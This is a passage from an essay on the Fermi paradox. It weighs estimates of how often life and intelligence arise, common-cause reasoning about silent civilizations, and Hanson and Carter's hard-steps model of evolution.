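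$$d\times\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

The range assigned to the lifetime, eight powers of ten, has a standard deviation of about 2.3, compared with 50 for the origin of life. Under the formula, the origin of life accounts for 99.8% of any shortfall and the lifetime for 0.2%.

This reasoning is correct but easy to overinterpret. It points to the origin of life because that is the step we know least about, not because anyone has found that it is hard. The split also assumes that the chances of past and future steps are independent.

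The conclusion can flip if we learn more about the past. Sandberg and colleagues put the threshold at about seven powers of ten of uncertainty, roughly what they allow for the lifetime. If biologists showed that life begins on at least one habitable planet in a thousand, the range for the origin of life would match the one for intelligence, 0.001 to 1. With the other ranges unchanged, roughly 70% of any shortfall would be attributed to the lifetime, which would make the same silence rather bad news.

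### How much rests on the origin of life?

Nearly all of the result for the observable universe comes from the uncertainty about life's origin. Even if every other factor takes its most favorable value, that uncertainty gives a 41% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If the range for life's origin is narrowed to 0.001 to 1, even the worst combination of factors gives 10⁻⁸ civilizations per galaxy, or about a thousand across 100 billion galaxies, so it becomes practically impossible that we are alone in the observable universe. The expected number in our own Galaxy would still have about a one-in-four chance of being below one, mostly because civilizations might not stay detectable for long.

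The argument for a huge spread is that nobody knows what the first self-copying molecule had to be. If it was one exact chain of 30 RNA units, each of four kinds, random assembly would produce it about once in 10¹⁸ tries. For an exact chain of 100 units, it would be about once in 10⁶⁰. Neither figure is an estimate of the real odds, because many different sequences might have worked and chemistry might have favored some of them. But a modest change in what life needs changes the odds by 42 powers of ten. Sandberg and colleagues add more than 20 powers of ten for uncertainty about the volume where the molecule could have formed, which could be a whole ocean or pockets of brine in ice.

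Kipping and Lewis give a reason to expect that life probably begins on almost all Earth-like planets or almost none. They borrow the physicist Edwin Jaynes's example of dropping an unknown compound into many beakers of water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any, since an even split would require the small differences between beakers to fall on both sides of the threshold for dissolving. This argument supports the two-sided shape of the distribution, but not any particular width.

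The method is biased, because a fraction can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily close to zero. Wider uncertainty about life's origin therefore tends to make an empty universe seem more likely. If a chemist proposes a new way for life to begin, someone who treats the proposal as extra uncertainty will wrongly conclude that life is rarer. Rates from different routes add up, so a new route can only make life more common. If there were ten unrelated routes, each with an even chance of being fast, at least one would almost certainly be fast. Real routes probably share difficulties, so this argument isn't conclusive, but I expect a model that added up routes to be less pessimistic.

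### What Earth's early life adds

Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest fossils are 3.7 billion years old, and carbon isotopes suggest there may have been life 4.1 billion years ago. In 2024, a team of biologists dated the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all life today descends, to about 4.2 billion years ago. If that date is right, life began within about 200 million years of the oceans forming.

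Life's early start on Earth is weaker evidence that life begins easily than it seems, because of an observation selection effect. Only planets that produce observers have anyone to ask how easily life begins. If intelligence usually takes around four billion years to evolve, and a planet stays habitable for little more than five billion, observers will find that life began early on their planet even if it rarely does elsewhere.

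Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculated how much evidence survives this effect. ("Abiogenesis" means the origin of life from nonliving matter.) Let *T* be the time for which Earth can support life, and *t* the time before the first evidence of life. Suppose that life and intelligence both normally take much longer than *T*. On the few planets that get both in time, early starts are more common than late ones because they leave more room for intelligence, and the chance that life began within the first *t* years is about 2*t*/*T*. Without the selection effect it would be *t*/*T*. If life normally begins fast, the chance is close to one. The odds in favor of a fast origin are therefore at least

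$$\frac{T}{2t}=\frac{5.3}{2\times0.204}\approx 13$$

with times in billions of years. The method goes back to *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), which gave odds of about three to one from the fossils and nine to one from the isotopes. Statisticians often call anything above ten to one strong evidence. Kipping finds that the odds stay above ten whatever Earth's remaining habitable time turns out to be.

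He cautions that the date of the common ancestor may not hold up and that conditions like Earth's may be rare. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) notes that this ancestor already had complex metabolism, early immune defenses and an ecosystem around it. If the date is right, life must have begun even earlier, but so much complexity so soon is also a reason to doubt the date. Another weakness is that the formula treats intelligence as one slow step. With five slow steps after the origin of life, the odds would drop to about five to one.

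Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, examine the 2020 version of the method. They find that once life is assumed to be rare, assuming it is a trillion times rarer hardly changes how well the hypothesis predicts that life starts early on a planet with observers. They conclude, as Brewer (2008) had already argued in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, that early life doesn't rule out very low rates of origin.

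I don't think this conflicts with Kipping. Odds of thirteen to one mean much more to someone who started out undecided than to someone who already had strong reasons to think life's origin was a fluke. In *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023), Balbi and Lingam show how different the starting points can be. A uniform prior on the chance of life assigns only a one-in-a-thousand chance to values below 0.001. A log-uniform prior gives every power of ten the same weight, and a third option favors values near zero. According to *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), David Spiegel and Edwin Turner similarly concluded in 2012 that the prior dominates what we can infer from Earth about how often life begins.

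Sandberg and colleagues started out roughly undecided about whether life is rare, so we can apply Kipping's odds to their model. The chance that life is rare then falls from about 50% to 7%, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52% to about 16%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to about 5%. This makes an empty sky a good deal more surprising. The most likely reason it might still be unsurprising is that intelligence rarely evolves. Sandberg and colleagues chose their range for the chance of intelligence, 0.001 to 1, only for illustration, and they think our real uncertainty about it could be as wide as for the origin of life.

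Baak and Snoek object that the original analysis left out the one known civilization, ours. They build on Whitmire (2025), who argues in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began, just as we would ask how probable heads was before a coin landed. Baak and Snoek therefore discard every combination of factors that predicts fewer than 0.051 civilizations in the observable universe, because the chance of even one existing would then have been below 5%. In their version of the model, this lowers the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 48% to 32%, and in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%.

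The second drop depends on counting only sites in the observable universe. If the universe continues far beyond that, someone will exist somewhere even at much lower rates, and may well see nobody else. Brewer and colleagues use nearly the same formula but count every suitable site in the universe, so on their account our existence rules out only rates so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere.

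### An explanation or a restatement?

Sandberg and colleagues say that their result removes any need for speculative mechanisms that make civilizations fail or hide. They are right that an empty sky shouldn't surprise someone this uncertain about the factors, just as tails shouldn't surprise someone who doesn't know how a coin landed. But each factor has one actual value, and if the sky is empty, at least one of those values must be very small. We don't know which one or why, and it still makes sense to ask.

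A very improbable origin of life would be a Great Filter by Hanson's definition, so dissolving the paradox does not remove the filter. Saying only that some factor must be tiny restates the fact that we see no other civilizations. An explanation would be more specific, for example that life needs a particular 100-unit molecule to form by chance. Chemists could refute that by finding a much shorter molecule that copies itself.

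The same chemistry would then be a common explanation, of a sort, for nearly every lifeless planet. But nothing would have to stop life on those planets, just as nothing has to stop most lottery tickets from winning. There would be few or no failed civilizations, so Bostrom would have little reason to look for something that destroys them. His question matters if life and intelligence are both common, and Kipping's odds make it more likely that life is.

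## When do many failures point to a shared cause?

Suppose that life and intelligence are both common, so that many civilizations have reached our stage, but none has expanded visibly. One thing may have stopped them all, or they may have failed for different reasons. Philosophers have closely studied when it is reasonable to infer a common cause, mostly with examples about sick actors and related species, and their results apply fairly directly to civilizations.

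### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. Two events *A* and *B* are positively correlated if they happen together more often than they would by chance:

$$P(A\text{ and }B) > P(A)\,P(B)$$

According to the principle, if *A* and *B* are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause *C*. This cause comes before both and makes each more probable. It also *screens off* *A* from *B*, meaning that once we know whether *C* happened, learning whether *A* happened doesn't change the probability of *B*.

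$$P(A\text{ and }B\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\,P(B\mid C)$$

The same equation has to hold when *C* is absent.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. They usually eat together, and sometimes the food is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to this example. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. The food accounts for the whole excess, because the illnesses are independent among nights with bad food and also among nights with good food.

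Reichenbach's inference relies on a pattern over many nights. On any particular night when both actors are ill, there is an 88% chance that the food was bad and about a one in eight chance that two unrelated illnesses coincided. According to the encyclopedia entry, the principle alone does not justify inferring the cause of a single coincidence.

The principle also concerns a single earlier event that affects both actors. If the leading man catches a cold from his landlady and the leading lady catches one from her sister, the same kind of thing has made them both ill, but their illnesses have no common cause in Reichenbach's sense. For civilizations, the principle therefore covers a shared event, such as hostile probes that visit everyone, but not a recurring cause, such as a weapon that each civilization invents for itself.

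### Sober's version

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, approaches common causes by asking which hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. He uses the law of likelihood (Sober 2018, *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*), under which evidence *E* favors *H*₁ over *H*₂ precisely when *P*(*E* | *H*₁) is greater than *P*(*E* | *H*₂). The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly *E* favors *H*₁.

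This version works for a single night at the theatre. If the food was bad, the chance that both actors are ill is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If it was good, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The evidence therefore favors bad food by 64 to 1. Since the food is good nine times as often as it is bad, the final odds of bad food are 64 to 9, which gives the same 88% as before.

The biological counterpart of bad food is a common ancestor. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, prove that a trait shared by two species favors common ancestry over separate ancestry if five assumptions hold:

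- Each species has the same chance of having the trait whether or not the two share an ancestor.
- Once we know the ancestors' traits, the two species evolve independently.
- If the ancestors are separate, their traits are independent of each other.
- None of the probabilities involved is exactly zero or one.
- An ancestor's having the trait changes the chance of it in both descendants in the same direction.

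How strongly the trait favors common ancestry depends partly on how common it would be anyway. If a species has the trait with probability *p* and the supposed ancestor is very recent, the likelihood ratio is about 1/*p*. A rare trait is good evidence and a nearly universal one is poor evidence. Darwin noticed something similar when he wrote that the shape whales share with fish reveals almost nothing about their ancestry. Swimming favors that shape in any lineage. (The rule has exceptions. Sober and Steel show that a useful trait can be strong evidence if selection tends to keep it in place, which may be why the shared bone layout of a human hand and a bat's wing is so convincing.)

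Failure could easily be nearly universal among civilizations. If each civilization has a 99% chance of failing, the failure of two favors a shared event by a factor of only 1/0.99, or 1.01. This factor grows with the number of failures. For a shared event that settles every civilization's fate at once, it is 1/*p*ⁿ⁻¹, where *p* is each civilization's chance of failing and *n* is the number of failures. At 99%, a thousand failures give a factor of about 23,000, but at 99.9999%, they give only 1.001.

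The assumption about direction can also be wrong, because a condition that affects everyone can make it less likely that everyone fails. Suppose uranium is plentiful in some regions of the Galaxy and scarce in others. Warlike civilizations destroy themselves where it is plentiful, and peaceful ones run out of energy where it is scarce. If a warlike civilization and a peaceful one have both failed, they can't have shared a region, because one of them would have survived there. Sober and Steel construct a biological example with a similar structure, in which the shared trait has a probability of about 0.26 under separate ancestry and 0.02 under common ancestry.

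### Bread prices and sea levels

Sober also devised the best-known counterexample to Reichenbach's principle and defends it in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001). Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over a long period, but nobody thinks that one causes the other or that they share a cause. *Common Cause Abduction* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2012) reproduces Sober's illustrative figures for eight years. Both rise every year, the sea level from 22 to 31 and the price of bread from 4 to 20, and both are below average in the first four years and above average in the last four. High seas and high prices therefore coincide in half of the years, twice as often as they would by chance.

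Defenders of the principle reply that successive years are not independent draws. If the sea is high this year, it will probably be high next year too, so a correlation in eight years of data need not reflect a correlation in the underlying probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry presents this reply but notes that an actor's illness can also last for several days, so anyone who excludes all such series may have to exclude the theatre company example as well. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, also finds problems with the attempts to answer the counterexample.

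Dziurosz-Serafinowicz argues that a common cause might predict the bread prices and sea levels as well as separate causes do, but that we know enough about local weather and economies to give it a much lower prior probability than separate causes.

We could make a similar mistake if we had better evidence about extraterrestrials. Suppose archaeologists recovered the records of two dead civilizations and found that in both, weapons had become more destructive every century until the end. The two trends would match closely, but each civilization could have developed its weapons for its own reasons, without any event that affected both.

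### What if every case fails?

In a sample of a thousand civilizations that have all failed, the failures are not correlated. The frequency of failure is 1, and so is the frequency with which any two civilizations both fail. Since 1 = 1 × 1, there is no excess of joint failures for a common cause to explain. If the two actors had been ill on every night of the tour, nobody could tell from the record whether they tended to fall ill together.

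A correlation needs some variation, and we know of no surviving civilizations and have no dates for any that died. A correlation might appear if half of the civilizations had survived and the survivors were all in one part of the Galaxy. If we knew when each civilization had died, and the deaths had spread outward from one point at a steady speed, a shared event would be the obvious explanation.

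Malcolm Forster would count unanimous failure heavily against a shared cause. In *Sober's Principle of Common Cause and The Problem of Comparing Incomplete Hypotheses*, he argued against Sober that statistical correlations are what common cause hypotheses explain. If so, unanimous failure gives them nothing to explain.

That seems too strict, and Reichenbach himself sometimes put his principle more loosely. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes him as writing, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." Reichenbach's example was two lamps in a room that suddenly go out together. Even without a record of earlier evenings, we look for a blown fuse because both bulbs are unlikely to have burned out together by chance.

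The theatre example shows that "must" is too strong, but the reasoning about the lamps is sound. It is also the only kind of support available here, because unanimous failure can favor a shared cause only to the extent that it would be improbable if each civilization had failed for its own reason.

### How improbable is unanimous failure?

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for the real Galaxy. Suppose that *K* = 1,000 civilizations have reached our stage and that all of them have failed. (Ours hasn't, but leaving it out would hardly change the results.) One hypothesis, which we give a prior of 1%, is that a shared cause stops them all, either a shared event or a recurring cause that stops every civilization. The other is that the civilizations' fates are separate and each has a chance *s* of success.

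If we know that *s* is 1%, the chance that all thousand fail separately is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 4.3\times10^{-5}$$

and Bayes' rule raises the probability of the shared cause to

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 4.3\times10^{-5}}\approx 0.996$$

But nobody knows *s*. We could treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), and average the chance of unanimous failure over all of them:

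$$\int_0^1 (1-s)^{1000}\,ds=\frac{1}{1001}\approx 0.001$$

If we instead treat every power of ten between one in a million and one as equally likely (a log-uniform prior), the average is about 0.46.

| Belief about the chance of success | Chance that all 1,000 fail separately | Probability of the shared cause afterwards | Failures needed to make it as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.6% | About 460 |
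| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 91% | 98 |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻⁶ to 1 | 0.46 | 2% | About 1.3 million |

We can start with the same 1% prior for a shared cause, observe the same thousand failures, and end up either nearly certain of that cause or barely more confident in it than before.

With a thousand civilizations, unanimous failure is unsurprising if the success rate is well below one in a thousand, and practically impossible if the rate is well above that. So when the rate is uncertain, the chance of unanimous failure is close to the prior probability that the rate is below one in a thousand, which explains the second column. That probability is 0.001 under the uniform prior. Under the log-uniform prior it is one half, because rates below one in a thousand cover three of the prior's six powers of ten.

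Whether the absence of advanced civilizations points to a shared cause therefore depends on how confident we were, before looking, that separate civilizations would often succeed. People who find a shared cause compelling usually say something like "surely one in a hundred would have made it", and their conclusion rests almost entirely on that confidence. It isn't clear what could justify it, since we have never seen a civilization get past our stage and our own history doesn't tell us how many do.

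The log-uniform result also depends on the lower limit of the range of success rates, and the choice of one in a million was arbitrary. Raising that limit to one in a thousand, with everything else unchanged, would give the shared cause a probability of 24%.

### Independent fates that look correlated

In the uniform case, the civilizations' fates are independent once the success rate is fixed, but they look correlated to someone who doesn't know the rate.

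Before we learn anything, the uniform prior gives each civilization a one-half chance of failing. If we hear that one has failed, low success rates become more credible, and the chance that the next one fails rises to two thirds. After two failures it is three quarters, and after 999 failures it is 1,000/1,001. Multiplying these chances gives the figure in the table:

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\cdots\times\frac{1000}{1001}=\frac{1}{1001}$$

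If we had ignored what each failure taught us about the rest, we would have multiplied one half by itself a thousand times and got about 10⁻³⁰¹. We would then have wrongly concluded that the case for a shared cause was overwhelming.

The civilizations in this example don't influence each other, and the apparent correlation between their fates would disappear if we knew the success rate. Mathematically, the rate screens off each civilization's fate from the others, as Reichenbach's common cause *C* would. But a rate is not an event, and Reichenbach's principle applies to objective probabilities, so a correlation that exists only because we don't know the rate gives us no reason to look for a common cause in the Galaxy.

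Verendel and Häggström model the great silence as *N* independent trials with the same unknown chance of success. Each additional failed site lowers their estimate of that chance, even if no mechanism connects one site to another. They explain that they begin with a prior instead of estimating the rate from repeated experiments because we observe the silence only once, and repeating that observation makes almost no sense.

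The same reasoning limits what we can learn about recurring causes. If every civilization invents a weapon that only one in 10,000 survives, the chance that a thousand civilizations all fail is about 90%. The chance is the same if a mixture of wars, plagues and decisions to stay at home lets through only one in 10,000. Unanimous failure therefore gives us no reason to prefer the weapon to the mixture, however large *K* is. To tell them apart, we would have to know why the civilizations failed.

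Rejecting a shared cause doesn't improve our own prospects much. If we start from the log-uniform prior, see a thousand failures and conclude that the fates were separate, we should give the next civilization about one chance in 6,300 of succeeding. With the uniform prior, it would be about one in 1,000. Only someone certain from the start that the success rate was 1% could still give the next civilization a 1% chance after a thousand failures.

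### Were there any failures to explain?

The thousand failures discussed so far are an assumption. Bostrom points out that if intelligent life is improbable enough, we are probably the only civilization in the Galaxy and perhaps in the observable universe. The sky would then look the same as it would after a thousand failures, but there would be no failures to explain.

Reichenbach knew that his room had two lamps. Someone who looks through the window of an unfamiliar house and sees a dark room can't tell whether a fuse has blown or the room has no lamps.

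We can add this possibility to the illustration's most favorable case for a shared cause, in which separate civilizations have a known 1% chance of success. We give even odds to *K* being 1,000 and to *K* being one, in which case we are alone. If *K* is 1,000, the shared cause still has a 1% chance of being real, so its overall starting probability is 0.5%.

| Hypothesis | Before the silence | Chance of silence | After the silence |
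|---|---|---|---|
| We are alone | 50% | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 civilizations and a shared cause | 0.5% | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 civilizations with separate fates | 49.5% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.004% |

As before, the silence practically rules out a thousand separate fates. But nearly all of their probability goes to the hypothesis that we are alone, because it started out a hundred times more probable than the shared cause and predicts the silence equally well. The shared cause rises only from 0.5% to 1%, whereas it rose to 99.6% when we knew that there had been a thousand civilizations.

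The argument does not depend on starting with even odds. After allowing for life's early start on Earth, the model of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave about a 16% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. If we use that as the starting probability, the probability of a shared cause comes out at 5%. For a shared cause to be as likely as not, we would have to be about 99% sure beforehand that there were a thousand civilizations.

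The silence could mean that something stopped a great many civilizations or, as Hart concluded, that they never existed. Our choice between these explanations depends on whether we find a near-universal cause of failure more credible than a near-universal absence of civilizations.

*K* could also lie somewhere in between. If only ten civilizations had reached our stage and each had a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten failed, so their failures wouldn't need a shared explanation.

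The case for a shared cause therefore needs independent evidence that *K* is large. Without it, we can't count the missing civilizations as failed ones. Some philosophers find this evidence in our own existence, using the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in our situation exist. Others look for it in biology.

### Is one cause simpler than many?

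Even people who accept all this may feel that one cause explains the absence better than a thousand separate misfortunes, simply because it is a single cause. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz puts this idea in terms of probability. If *A* and *B* are independent causes, both occurring is less probable than *A* occurring, so a hypothesis with one cause should be more probable than one with two.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only when the longer hypothesis includes the single cause. "A weapon destroyed them all" is not part of "wars destroyed 400, diseases destroyed 350 and the other 250 stayed at home". These are rival accounts, and the rules of probability alone don't determine which is more probable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz allows simplicity only as a way to choose between hypotheses that are otherwise equal.

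Comparing a shared cause with one particular list of separate causes is also misleading. If there are three ways to fail, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign them to a thousand civilizations, a number with 478 digits, and everyone fails in the same way in only three of those assignments. Any particular mixed list is extremely improbable, but someone who says that the causes were mixed is claiming only that one of the many mixed lists is correct.

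Sober is skeptical of simplicity as a reason in itself to prefer a theory. In his 2026 article on Ockham's razor for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he writes that when a preference for common causes is plausible, its justification usually depends on empirical assumptions. In a review of Sober's 2015 book *Ockham's Razors*, Daniel Steel attributes to him the view that simplicity matters only when something else, such as likelihood, gives it weight. Sober also doubts that simpler theories start with higher priors.

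Sober makes an exception for cases in which one theory consists of *A* and another of both *A* and *B*. The shorter theory can't be less probable, whatever the evidence. If nothing supports *B*, we may as well leave it out, which he distinguishes from denying it. For the great silence, *A* could be "very few civilizations succeed" and *B* could be "a single cause stops the rest". This uncontroversial use of Ockham's razor leads us to assert that success is rare and leave the cause open, so it doesn't favor one cause over many.

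A unified explanation can also be more complicated than the separate ones it replaces. Sober's encyclopedia article describes a dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what other animals see. One side explains the results of many experiments by a single ability to read minds, the other explains each result by a simpler response to behavior, and both appeal to simplicity. Similarly, a war on one planet and a plague on another are both easy to understand. A single cause may sound simpler, but the explanation has to describe how it stops solitary species, crowded ones and societies of machines, and that description could be complicated.

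A shared cause also has to stop almost every civilization. The illustration assumed that it stopped all of them. If it is instead a recurring danger that spares one civilization in a hundred, and those spared go on to expand, we should expect about ten expansions from a thousand civilizations, and the chance of seeing none is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The chance is the same if each civilization meets a separate fate with a 1% chance of success, so the recurring danger explains the failure of all thousand no better than separate causes do. If the danger spares only one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no expansions rises to 37%.

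The prior probability of an exceptionless cause has to account for uncertainty about whether any real danger is so reliable. Someone might think it 50% likely that all civilizations face some common danger, but give only one chance in a thousand that such a danger stops every civilization. The exceptionless cause then starts at 0.05% instead of 1%. After a thousand failures, its probability would still reach 92% for someone who knew that civilizations otherwise have a 1% chance of success. It would reach 33% with the uniform prior on that chance, and about 0.1% with the log-uniform prior.

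## Can a series of separate obstacles do the same work?

Hanson's original argument does not need a single cause. In the 1998 essay, Hanson estimated that the evolution of intelligent life took about nine hard steps and added two other obstacles: starting with the right sort of planet and star, and getting through the period just ahead of us without destroying ourselves or permanently banning colonization. If a site passes each of the eleven once in a hundred tries, the chance that it passes them all is

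$$0.01^{11}=10^{-22}$$

If a star must pass eleven obstacles to produce an advanced civilization, each with a one in a hundred chance of success, we should expect about one success among the 10²² stars in the observable universe, although no obstacle would look especially formidable alone. The chances need only average one in a hundred on a logarithmic scale, so a step with one chance in 10,000 can offset another that nearly always succeeds.

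Milder obstacles have the same effect if there are enough of them. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, supposes that intelligence requires a number of independent conditions, each of which holds half the time. Ten conditions leave one planet in 1,024, and a hundred leave about one in 10³⁰. He traces much of the disagreement about extraterrestrials to the number of conditions, since optimists count a few and pessimists count thousands. His prior, spread over the possible numbers of conditions, gives an 18% chance that anyone else exists in the observable universe. Under other assumptions, the figure ranges from 1.4% to 47%.

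Multiplying probabilities like this can count the same improbability twice. In *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) describe this objection to lists of the rare features that made Earth suitable for complex life. If Earth could not have formed without Jupiter, for example, it is wrong to multiply the rarity of Earths by the rarity of Jupiters. Hanson's sequence avoids the mistake as long as each 1% is the chance of a step given all the earlier ones. But nobody has measured these chances, and Hanson instead worked out how small they would have to be to explain why we see no advanced civilizations.

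### Five locks in an hour

The nine biological steps come from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter noticed that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and that the Sun's total lifetime is about 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of a star are unrelated enough that their timescales could easily have differed by many powers of ten. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have found ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, most planets run out of time, and the few that succeed tend to do so fairly late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that our evolution included one or two hard steps, each with an expected waiting time much longer than a planet stays habitable.

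Hanson illustrates the model with a person who has one hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, each with ten numbers. The person opens all five within the hour in only about one attempt in 10,000. The last column shows what happens in those successful attempts.

| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
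|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | | 0.24 |

The five-dial lock is ten times harder than the four-dial lock, but successful attempts at either take about a quarter of an hour on average. Anyone who spent longer than an hour on either lock failed, so those attempts aren't counted in the average. Similarly, we can't tell how hard a step was from how long it took on Earth.

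The derivation is short. Suppose that step *i* happens at a constant rate *fᵢ*, so that its expected time is 1/*fᵢ*. The probability density for its taking a time *tᵢ* is

$$f_i\,e^{-f_i t_i}\approx f_i$$

where the approximation holds because *fᵢtᵢ* is tiny for a hard step throughout the habitable window *W*. The joint density for *n* hard steps is therefore about *f*₁*f*₂…*fₙ*, which doesn't depend on the times at all. Every way of dividing the window among the steps and the time left over is equally likely, and each share averages *W*/(*n* + 1). The rates matter only for how often a planet succeeds:

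$$P\approx f_1f_2\cdots f_n\,\frac{W^n}{n!}$$

Under this formula, Hanson's numbers don't give the 10⁻¹⁸ chance he needs. He took 0.3 billion years as the typical time that a hard step took on Earth and concluded that an expected time of 30 billion years would give each step a 1% chance. But all nine steps share the whole window, so any one of them can take longer than 0.3 billion years. With a window of five billion years, the chance of completing all nine is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, far above 10⁻¹⁸. Hanson could get 10⁻¹⁸ by assuming expected times of about 120 billion years instead, since nobody knows the real ones.

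Wilman and colleagues write that on this model "the Great Filter would be time," because the planets that fail run out of time before the next step occurs.

A natural objection is that the model follows a single path to intelligence when evolution could have taken many. *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), by the probabilist David Aldous, calls the theory highly speculative and describes many objections to it, but shows mathematically that this one fails. A simple case, in which every branch out of a stage is hard, suggests why. Extra branches make intelligence more common overall, but planets still rarely leave any stage, so among those that followed our particular path, the hard steps divide the window just as they do in the single-path model.

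### The timing of life on Earth

If hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, the time Earth has left provides a rough count of them. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of step *m* out of *n* as

$$\langle t_m\rangle=\frac{m\,W}{n+1}$$

Carter assumed that Earth would be habitable for 10 billion years, which puts our arrival near the middle of that window and fits a single hard step. Later climate studies suggest that the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable much sooner, five or six billion years after it formed. We would then have arrived more than three quarters of the way through the window, which fits three to six steps.

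The count is sensitive to that end date. In 1998 Hanson saw gaps of about 0.3 billion years in the fossil record, counted seven to nine steps, and predicted that Earth would remain habitable for about another 0.3 billion years. In a later blog post, *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, he used an estimate of 1.75 to 3.25 billion more habitable years and reduced the count to one or two.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the number of steps and estimated how hard they are. Their fullest version has four steps: the origin of life, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction and intelligence. They used a log-uniform prior for the expected time of each step, from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years, then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the observation selection effect.

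The update lowered from 18% to 0.03% the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. The probability that this chance is above one in 10²⁴ fell from 71% to 11%.

The fossil dates contribute less to these results than they might seem to. They are strong evidence against fast steps, because a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever have taken a billion. But like the evidence from life's early start, they barely distinguish very slow rates from far slower ones, so the prior alone determines how much weight the slowest rates get. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how restrictive the prior would have to be to change the answer. In a three-step version, it would have to rule out expected times above about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance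 of arising on a planet like ours. They consider such a limit unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life in particular.

Other evidence could overturn their conclusion for individual steps. Finding a second, independent origin of life would rule out the slowest rates for that step, as would evidence that life began within five million years of Earth becoming habitable. An earlier date for eukaryotes would help much less, because even eukaryote fossils three billion years old would not rule out an expected time of more than a trillion years for that step.

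The model also leads to a prediction about other stars. The chance of success grows as *Wⁿ*, and a typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years, 200 times the window assumed for Earth. If its planets were as suitable as ours and the steps were very hard, intelligence would be 40,000 times as likely to arise there with two steps and 1.6 billion times as likely with four. Most observers should then orbit red dwarfs, but we don't. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes those planets worse for complex life by a factor of more than 10,000. If astronomers find those planets perfectly habitable, it will be hard to keep both the model and the assumption that we are typical observers.

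### Steps that may only look hard

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) accept that Earth's record looks rather like a series of hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans. They are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. Each also seems to have happened just once. Biologists usually take this as a sign that a step was improbable, but Mills and colleagues dispute that inference.

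One reason is that rival lineages may have died out without leaving a trace. For example, the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants acquired theirs. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a similar lineage had appeared and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know. One published estimate allows for at least ten separate origins of life on Earth, with descendants of only one alive today.

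The first organisms to take a step may also have prevented others from repeating it. Organisms established in a niche can outcompete newcomers before the newcomers adapt to it. They can also change the planet. Life began in an atmosphere without oxygen and later added oxygen to it, which probably made a second origin of life much harder.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to slow changes in Earth's surface conditions. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals probably could not have evolved during the first 52% of that history. If each step was fairly likely once conditions allowed it, humans arrived late because oxygen took so long to build up. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps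 model, and they note that hard steps would return in another form if the rise of oxygen was itself unlikely.

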